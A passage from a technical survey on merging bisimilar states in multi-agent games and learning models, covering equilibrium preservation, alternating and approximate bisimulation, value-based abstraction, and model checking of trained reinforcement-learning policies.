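| Past states, two players | no | yes, if the goals are closed | yes |
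| Past labels | yes | yes | yes |
| Past states, same action after bisimilar histories | yes | yes | yes |

Requiring a goal to be closed ensures that it does not depend on distinctions that either model erases. Two finite sequences of joint actions are equivalent if they are linked by a chain of sequences, where each neighbouring pair passes through the same states in at least one of the two models. A goal is closed if, whenever an infinite sequence achieves it, so does every other infinite sequence whose initial segments are all equivalent to the corresponding segments of the first.

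Gutierrez and colleagues extend the positive results for strategies based on joint actions or labels to models in which a joint action can lead to several possible states. They also built EVE, a tool that searches for equilibria in strategies based on past joint actions. Its method relies on the fact that merging states preserves these equilibria.

### Two players, and labels that reveal the actions

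With two players, neither has to work out who deviated. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium exactly when, for each player who misses their goal, the opponent's strategy would prevent that player from reaching it whatever they did. For goals about labels, Gutierrez and colleagues show how to turn such strategies into ones that work in both models.

When goals are about joint actions, merging states can still remove a Nash equilibrium, because a player may need to know which deviation the opponent chose. In one two-player counterexample, player 1 can deviate to b or to c. To be sure of stopping player 1, player 2 must answer b with a′ or b′, and c with a or b. Player 2 can do this if b and c lead to separate states, so an equilibrium exists, but merging those states removes it.

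The coordination game belongs in this column, since its rewards depend on joint actions. Merging can therefore be unsafe even with only two players, but it is safe when the labels record the actions. Iterated Boolean games meet this condition by definition. Each player controls some true-or-false variables and acts by setting their values, and the next state's label lists exactly the variables just made true. The labels therefore identify every joint action, so two histories that are bisimilar state by state must be identical. Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that in such games bisimulation preserves Nash equilibria for any number of players and for all the kinds of strategy and goal above.

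The same reasoning applies to any deterministic game in which each state's label records the joint action that led to it. The drawback is that fewer states merge. In the three-player example, s₁ and s₁′ would have different labels and stay separate.

### Comparing what players can enforce

Ordinary bisimulation was not designed for games, so one might hope that a relation designed for them would do better. Alternating simulation compares what a chosen group of players can enforce in two models. Alur, Henzinger and colleagues, in *Alternating Refinement Relations*, define it through a contest between a challenger and a defender. To test whether state t simulates state s for a group A, they repeat four steps:

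1. The challenger chooses actions for the players in A at s.
2. The defender chooses actions for the players in A at t.
3. The challenger chooses actions for everyone else at t.
4. The defender chooses actions for everyone else at s, and must make the labels of the two next states agree.

If the defender can do this for ever, t simulates s for A, and A can enforce from t whatever it can enforce from s.

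Alur and colleagues give an example with two processes and two variables, x and y, which both start out false and can only change to true. In one system, the first process controls x and the second controls y. In an altered version, the second process controls both variables as long as both are false. The two processes can jointly produce the same behaviour in either system, but in the altered version the second process can enforce more and the first less. Alternating simulation detects this difference, and for finite systems a program can check for such a simulation in polynomial time.

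The matching logic is alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), whose formulas can express that a group is able to guarantee some property whatever the others do. Alur and colleagues prove that t simulates s for A exactly when t satisfies every formula that s satisfies in a certain fragment of ATL. This fragment includes only guarantees by A, and it applies "not" only to labels. The same holds for the corresponding fragment of the larger logic ATL*.

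*On Probabilistic Alternating Simulations* (Zhang and Pang, 2010) extends the relation to games with random transitions and randomised actions. The order of the four choices stays the same, but each choice can now be randomised, and a weight function must match the two resulting distributions over next states. The relation preserves formulas stating that players from A can guarantee a property with probability at least α, or more than α, in the next state or within a fixed number of steps. For properties without a deadline, the result covers only "more than α".

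This is because a best strategy may not exist. In an example from the same paper, player 1 chooses a₁ or a₂ while an opponent chooses b₁ or b₂. Player 1 succeeds if the numbers match and fails permanently after (a₂, b₁), and the round repeats after (a₁, b₂). If player 1 chooses a₁ in every round with a fixed probability p below 1, such as 0.99, it succeeds with probability at least p. But if player 1 always chooses a₁, the opponent can choose b₂ in every round, and player 1 never succeeds.

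*An Algorithm for Probabilistic Alternating Simulation* (2011), by the same two researchers, gives a polynomial-time method for computing the largest such relation. The 2010 result showed only that the relation preserves certain formulas. Zhang and Pang (2019), in *Characterising Probabilistic Alternating Simulation for Concurrent Games*, add a logic that matches the relation exactly.

Alternating bisimulation, the two-way version of the relation, does not preserve Nash equilibria either. Gutierrez and colleagues observe that their two three-player games are equivalent under it. In both games, players 2 and 3 together can prevent p, and players 1 and 3 together can prevent q. An equilibrium in which player 3 succeeds needs a single strategy of player 3 that works for both purposes, but in the merged game they require different actions in the same state. ATL cannot express this requirement,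 because each guarantee in a formula may use a new strategy. Strategy Logic is more expressive. Its formulas can refer to the same strategy several times, so they can express that an equilibrium exists. They can therefore distinguish bisimilar games when strategies depend on past states. Gutierrez and colleagues prove that they cannot when strategies depend on past joint actions or past labels.

### Fix the learning rules before merging

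A modeller who wants to know where a given set of learners ends up should first fix their learning rules, then build the Markov chain and merge bisimilar states. The merged chain is not a sound basis for judging whether a player should abandon its rule.

For example, change the coordination game so that player 1 earns 3 from (b2, a2), and suppose the players open with (b1, a1). Under fictitious play they still repeat (b1, a1) for ever, so all these learning states merge into one. If player 1 instead switches to b2 for good after t rounds, player 2 takes t more rounds to follow, and player 1 earns nothing until then. Over the next 20 rounds, player 1 would earn 3(20 − t) by switching and 20 by staying. Switching is therefore better if t is at most 13, and staying is better if t is larger. The merged state covers both cases, so no single answer computed from it is right for both.

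A modeller who wants to study deviations must therefore leave the players' choices open and show that their strategies cannot depend on the distinctions that merging removes. The usual assumption that strategies depend on past states is especially awkward for learning agents. If we draw a repeated game as a single state with a loop, the history of states shows only how many rounds have passed, so fictitious play is not an available strategy. If strategies can depend on past joint actions, fictitious play is available however we draw the model.

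If strategies do depend on past states and the modeller can't rule out a harmful merge, the merged game can still sometimes show whether the original has an equilibrium. Gutierrez and colleagues prove that in deterministic games every equilibrium in label-based strategies corresponds to one in state-based strategies, and every equilibrium in state-based strategies to one in action-based strategies. So the original game has an equilibrium in state-based strategies if the merged game has one in label-based strategies, and has no such equilibrium if the merged game has none in action-based strategies. The three-player example meets neither condition, so there the modeller has to go back to the unmerged game.

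## Merging with bounded error, and agents whose training has ended

Every sound merge so far has required exact agreement, which works for players who randomise only in the first round. When players use smooth best response in every round, even a tiny difference in beliefs changes the probabilities with which they choose actions. Bisimulation then separates states that behave almost alike, and the exact quotient can be infinite. Particle-filter fictitious play has the same problem. Qu and colleagues left open how to bound the error from merging the states of such learners.

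### A tolerance on each step

Approximate bisimulation allows related states to differ slightly in their probabilities. Spork and colleagues define it with a tolerance ε between 0 and 1. Let R be a symmetric relation that relates every state to itself, and write R(A) for the set of states related to at least one member of A. R is an ε-bisimulation if any two related states s and t have the same labels and

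P(s, A) ≤ P(t, R(A)) + ε for every set of states A.

With ε = 0, this gives ordinary bisimilarity. For larger ε, if two processes start from related states s and t, we can pair their random moves so that each process keeps its own probabilities and the two successors are again related with probability at least 1 − ε.

The processes stay related for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^k, and their labels agree while they are related. The probability of any event that depends only on the labels in the first k steps therefore differs between s and t by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k.

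| Tolerance ε | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 0.634 | 1.000 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.095 | 0.632 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.095 |

A tolerance of one in a thousand sounds strict, but over 1000 rounds it allows an error of 0.63.

The tolerance does not help when players use exact best response. After the opening, each of their learning states has one successor, with probability 1. For any ε below 1, the definition then requires the successors of related states to be related too, so it relates only bisimilar states. The false loop in the game with the safe action c is therefore too large an error for any such tolerance to allow.

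### Why small errors can ruin long-run answers

A device that never fails and one that fails permanently with probability 0.001 in each round have 0.001-bisimilar working states. Within 1000 rounds the second device fails with probability 0.632, which equals the value in the table, so no smaller bound holds in general. With no limit on the number of rounds, the second device fails with probability 1. Spork and colleagues give a similar example with three states that are ε-bisimilar for every ε above 0, although their probabilities of ever reaching the same goal are 0, 1/2 and 1.

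This is a problem for questions about where learners end up, but giving a separate label to the states from which the goal cannot be reached partly fixes it. Related states then differ in their probability of ever reaching the goal by at most ε times the expected number of steps until the process reaches either the goal or a state with the new label. With this label, the two devices are no longer related, because only one of them can fail.

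Suppose two teams each have a 0.01 chance per round of settling permanently. The first team settles on a good equilibrium with probability 0.005 per round and on a bad one with the same probability, while the second does so with probabilities 0.004 and 0.006. The tolerance is 0.001 and settling takes 100 rounds on average, so the bound is 0.1. The true probabilities of a good ending are 0.5 and 0.4, so here too the bound is exact. The bound grows with the average settling time, so it works well only for learners that settle quickly.

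Approximate bisimilarity also does not divide states into classes. If s is close to t and t is close to u, then s and u may be twice as far apart. In a row of 1001 states, each may differ from the next by only 0.001 while the first has no chance of reaching some label and the last is certain to reach it. Merging every pair of neighbours would combine the first and last states despite their opposite behaviour.

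One can require the relation to form classes, but Spork and colleagues show that there may then be no single largest such relation, and that deciding whether any such relation links two given states is NP-complete. Exact partition refinement, by contrast, is fast. A looser definition compares only the probabilities of entering sets that contain every state related to any of their members. It can relate states with completely different behaviour, however small ε is.

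Agents that revise their choices at irregular moments need a continuous-time model, where each state has an exit rate that determines how long the process stays there. In *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains*, Spork, Baier and colleagues (2025) use an absolute tolerance for the probabilities of where the process goes next and a relative tolerance for the exit rate. An older method compares only the products of these probabilities and the exit rate. In their example, changing these products by at most 1 hardly affects one chain, but in another it cuts the probability of moving to the goal from 1/2 to 1/21. The new relation distinguishes these cases and bounds the error in the probability of reaching a goal by a deadline.

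### Nearby states and nearby lotteries

For real-valued beliefs, it is natural to let related states be a small distance apart as well. *Verification of General Markov Decision Processes by Approximate Similarity Relations* (Haesaert, Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate, 2016) does this for controlled processes with a continuum of states. ε limits the distance between the observable outputs of related states, and δ limits the probability that their successors are unrelated. For every control input in the simple model, the real system must have an input that meets both limits.

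Their error bound uses the two numbers in different ways. To get a lower bound on the probability of an event in the real system, shrink the event by ε, compute its probability in the simple model and subtract γ. For an upper bound, enlarge the event by ε and add γ. Over N + 1 observations,

γ = 1 − (1 − δ)^(N+1).

In one example from Haesaert and colleagues, a heating controller should bring two rooms to between 20.5 and 21 degrees and keep them there. The simple model leaves out the random disturbances and the outdoor temperature. They choose ε = 0.16 and δ = 0.073, so the controller must aim for the narrower range of 20.66 to 20.84. In a simulation of 200 steps, the gap between the model and the rooms exceeded 0.16 four times, compared with a predicted maximum of about 15.

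The formal guarantee for an unbroken run is much weaker. Over ten observations γ is 0.53, and over 200 it is nearly 1. The simulation went well because the program reset the simple model to the rooms' actual temperatures whenever the two diverged. A model checker exploring the future cannot do this, because it has no real system to measure.

### A finite model for players who forget

These two tolerances can give a finite model of learners that have no exact finite model. In one example, both players in the coordination game use geometric fictitious play with α = 0.1, and smooth best response with τ = 1 in every round. After each update, the program rounds both beliefs to the nearest multiple of 0.0002.

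Rounding moves a belief by at most 0.0001. As long as the same actions occur in the true and the rounded process, each update multiplies the gap between their beliefs by 0.9. A gap of 0.001 shrinks to 0.0009, and rounding then adds at most 0.0001, so the gap never exceeds 0.001.

A gap of that size changes each player's probability of choosing an action by at most 0.0005, because the slope of the smooth response in this game is at most 1/(2τ). We can therefore pair the two processes' random draws so that they produce the same joint action with probability at least 0.999. So ε is 0.001 for beliefs, δ is 0.001 per round, and the model's probability for any event that depends only on actions in the first 100 rounds is off by at most 0.095.

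The model is finite but has about 100 million states, since each belief has 5001 possible values, giving about 25 million pairs, and each pair is combined with the last joint action. Halving the grid spacing halves δ but quadruples the number of states. At τ = 0.01, the value in the Sheffield example, the same grid would give δ = 0.1, which is too large to be useful, because players who choose more sharply react more strongly to small differences in belief.

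The construction needs forgetting, which stops rounding errors from accumulating. Under ordinary fictitious play, the step size depends on the round number, so the state would have to include the round number and the construction would be finite only up to a fixed number of rounds.

### Letting a program find the quotient

In that example we had to supply the relation by hand. *Bisimulation Learning* (2024) describes a method that automates this step for deterministic systems. It searches for a classifier, which assigns each state to one of finitely many classes, and a ranking function for each class. The ranking function's value falls with every step the system spends in the class, which proves that the system eventually leaves.

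The program proposes a classifier and ranking functions that fit a finite sample of states, then searches the whole state space for a state that violates the conditions. If it finds one, it adds that state to the sample and makes a new proposal. If no such state exists, the quotient is correct for all states, including those the program never sampled.

The result is a stutter quotient, which can be finite when the exact quotient is infinite. For Matching Pennies under fictitious play, the classifier is the joint action the players will play next.

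| Class | What shrinks by 1 each round | Next class |
|---|---|---|
| (H, T) | player 1's lead of H over T | (T, T) |
| (T, T) | player 2's lead of T over H | (T, H) |
| (T, H) | player 1's lead of T over H | (H, H) |
| (H, H) | player 2's lead of H over T | (H, T) |

The shrinking lead, rounded up, is the ranking function. Meanwhile, the other player's lead grows, so that player never switches first. These four lines prove that the players cycle through the four joint actions forever in this order.

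*Branching Bisimulation Learning* (2025) extends the method to systems where a state can have several possible successors. On standard benchmarks, its prototype performs about as well as mature tools at proving that programs terminate, and better on branching-time properties of infinite systems. Neither version handles probabilities. This matters little for the Sheffield players, because a program could treat each branch after the opening lottery as a separate deterministic system, but it would matter a great deal for players who randomise in every round.

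### Merging states with equal expected rewards

Researchers who study single agents often merge states by value. The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which one agent chooses an action in each state and the environment responds at random. The value of an action is the total future reward the agent can expect after taking it. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) orders the main ways of merging states from strict to loose.

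| Merged states must have | What survives merging |
|---|---|
| the same expected reward for each action and the same probability of moving into each class | the value of every policy that treats merged states alike, and label probabilities if the labels agree |
| the same action values under every such policy | the value of every such policy |
| the same action values under optimal play | the best actions and the optimal values |
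| a shared best action with the same value | that action and its value, but not the values of the others |
| a shared best action | the action itself, though planning in the merged model may miss it |

Merging states at the last level can make the planner choose a worse action. For example, from state u the agent can go left to s, which is worth 1, or right to w, which is worth 0.7. Another state, t, is worth 0. Only one action is available in s and t, so they trivially share a best action, and the last level allows them to be merged. If the merged model weights them equally, the combined state is worth 0.5, so the planner sends the agent right and loses 0.3 in value. The level above forbids the merge because s and t have different values.

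Even states with equal values can differ in properties that a model checker might verify. Suppose one state gives a reward of 0.5 for certain, while another gives 1 with probability 0.5 and nothing otherwise. Both have a value of 0.5, and if neither offers a choice of action, every level but the strictest merges them. Yet only the second state satisfies the property that the agent receives a reward of 1 with probability at least 0.4.

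The strictest level separates them only if the model gives each payoff its own successor state. If the modeller instead writes the payoff as a random reward on a single step, this level also compares only the average, 0.5, and merges them. To be safe, labels should record every outcome that a question may involve.

For learning players, the loosest level in the table has the same weakness as merging states that agree only on the next action.

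### Abstract games for trained agents

Once training ends, the agent's parameters stop changing. If its policy depends only on the current state of the environment, the model needs to track only that state, not the growing weights that made the earlier chains infinite. A finite environment with such agents is therefore a finite Markov chain, though it may still be far too large to check.

*An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors* (El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León, 2021) studies agents that collect six flags in a building with security cameras. The environment has about 15,000 states with one agent and about 820 million with three. The paper's abstract Markov game replaces single moves with options, which are short plans such as walking to the next room. All agents must finish their current options before any agent starts another.

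The relation between the two games is a stutter bisimulation, adapted to players who choose actions. For every joint action in one game, the other must have a joint option that leads to each class with the same probability. While carrying out that option, the agents may pass only through states related to the start and then states related to the end. El Mqirmi and colleagues prove that this preserves PCTL formulas without "next" or step limits. They extend the proof to expected rewards, although the relation does not compare rewards. This omission does not affect their experiment, because the labels record the collected flags on which the rewards depend.

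They first generated 1000 abstract joint policies and used the model checker Storm to check them against requirements such as a probability below 0.3 that the cameras catch agent 2. Only one policy met all the requirements. The agents then learned detailed behaviour with neural networks, while a program called a shield blocked any action that departed from the chosen policy.

| | Abstract model | Trained agents |
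|---|---|---|
| Cameras catch agent 2 | 0.297 | 0.118 |
| Cameras catch agent 3 | 0.176 | 0.052 |
| All three agents reach the goal | 0.839 | 0.838 |

The capture figures in the abstract model are higher because it assumes that the agents always pass the cameras in full view. Without the shield, agents in training departed from the policy in 61 per cent of episodes. The shield enforces a slightly weaker relation, in which agents can finish their options independently. That relation still preserves formulas about whether something ever happens, including those for the safety limits in the experiment. The paper gives no state count for the abstract game, so we do not know how many states merging removed.

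### Building only the states a policy reaches

Another way to keep the model small is to leave out everything the trained agent never does. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, start at the initial state and ask the policy for its action probabilities there. They add the states that those actions can lead to, and repeat this until no new states appear. The probability of moving from s to s′ is

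P(s, s′) = Σ π(a | s) T(s, a, s′),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in s, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that a then leads to s′. If the policy chooses "up" with probability 0.3, for instance, and "up" leads to a certain state with probability 0.2, this contributes 0.06. The method works for neural networks of any size, since it only queries them. No merging takes place, and the resulting chain is exact for the given policy and environment model.

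Gross and Spieker compare this with a shortcut that follows only the policy's most likely action in each state. The first two environments are simplified video games. In the third, an agent dodges two moving obstacles.

| Question | Likeliest action only | All possible actions | States in the whole environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: does the agent get across? | 123 states, probability 0.7 | 496 states, 0.7 | 496 |
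| Crazy Climber: does a falling object ever hit it? | 8192 states, 0 | 40,960 states, 1 | 40,960 |
| Avoidance: does it collide within 100 steps? | 625 states, 0.84 | 15,625 states, 0.84 | 15,625 |

In Crazy Climber, the shortcut makes a collision look impossible when it is certain. This is probably because the policy occasionally takes a risky action, and over unlimited rounds a small risk becomes a certainty, as with the device that fails once in a thousand rounds.

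Gross and Spieker write that the full environment model has more states than theirs, but in their results the two have the same number in every test. A policy that gives every action some chance can reach every state the environment allows. Their method reduces only the number of transitions, and it takes much longer: 1313 seconds for Crazy Climber, compared with 0.4 for the whole environment. However, it gives an answer about this particular policy, whereas the environment alone gives only the best or worst result that any policy could achieve.

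Deterministic policies can make the model much smaller. *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) applies the method to several agents who move in turn, by adding a variable that records whose turn it is. In a game where each agent repeatedly chooses between a safe and a risky slot machine, the full model for 23 agents has 100,663,296 states, and the full model for 24 agents exceeds the computer's memory. The model of 100 trained agents has 100 states, and each state has a single successor.

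The model grows again when chance plays a larger part. In a simplified Pokémon battle, the method built 6720 states for an endgame whose full model has over 31 million, but it did not finish within 24 hours when started from the beginning of a battle. Gross also reduces any stochastic policy to its most likely actions, so the Crazy Climber error could occur here too.

### What happens if learning resumes

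Verifying a frozen policy does not show what the agent will do if it keeps learning. In the three-player game with actions x and y, for example, if the players were frozen before the first round, a model checker would correctly report that player 1 always plays x. If player 1 keeps learning, it switches to y after one round.

A shield such as the one in the flag experiment avoids this by restricting what the agent can do, whatever it learns. This works only while the shield stays on and its model of the environment is accurate.

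Delgrange (2026) argues in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* that training first and verifying afterwards is too brittle for agents that must keep adapting. Many such agents rely on a learned model of their environment, and researchers estimate from data how much it differs from the real one. These estimates usually assume that the data come from a fixed policy. If a delivery robot learns to take a shortcut through an area it has rarely visited, its model may predict a safe trip because the robot has seen too little of the forklift traffic there. The old error estimate no longer applies to the places the robot now goes.

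Estimating a single transition probability near one half to within 0.001, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about a million observations. If ε is estimated from samples, the bound 1 − (1 − ε)^k is only as reliable as the estimate.

Delgrange proposes updating the error estimates during learning and accepting a new policy only if it improves on the current one under every model that fits the data. Such methods exist for small, finite problems, but they need a lot of data and do not yet scale.

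Language-model agents are harder to classify as frozen or learning. Their network weights may be fixed, but their actions depend on the text so far, so they can adapt within a single task. The state would have to include that text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10^4699 possible texts of 1000 pieces, so the chain is finite but too large to enumerate in practice.

Delgrange suggests modelling the environment instead. A language model would write a small probabilistic program that describes what the agent has observed, and a model checker such as Storm would test it against the task's requirements. The language model would then revise the program in response to any counterexample. The check would be exact for the program, but how well the program matches the world would still have to be estimated from the agent's observations. The paper presents this as a research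 agenda and reports no experiments with it.
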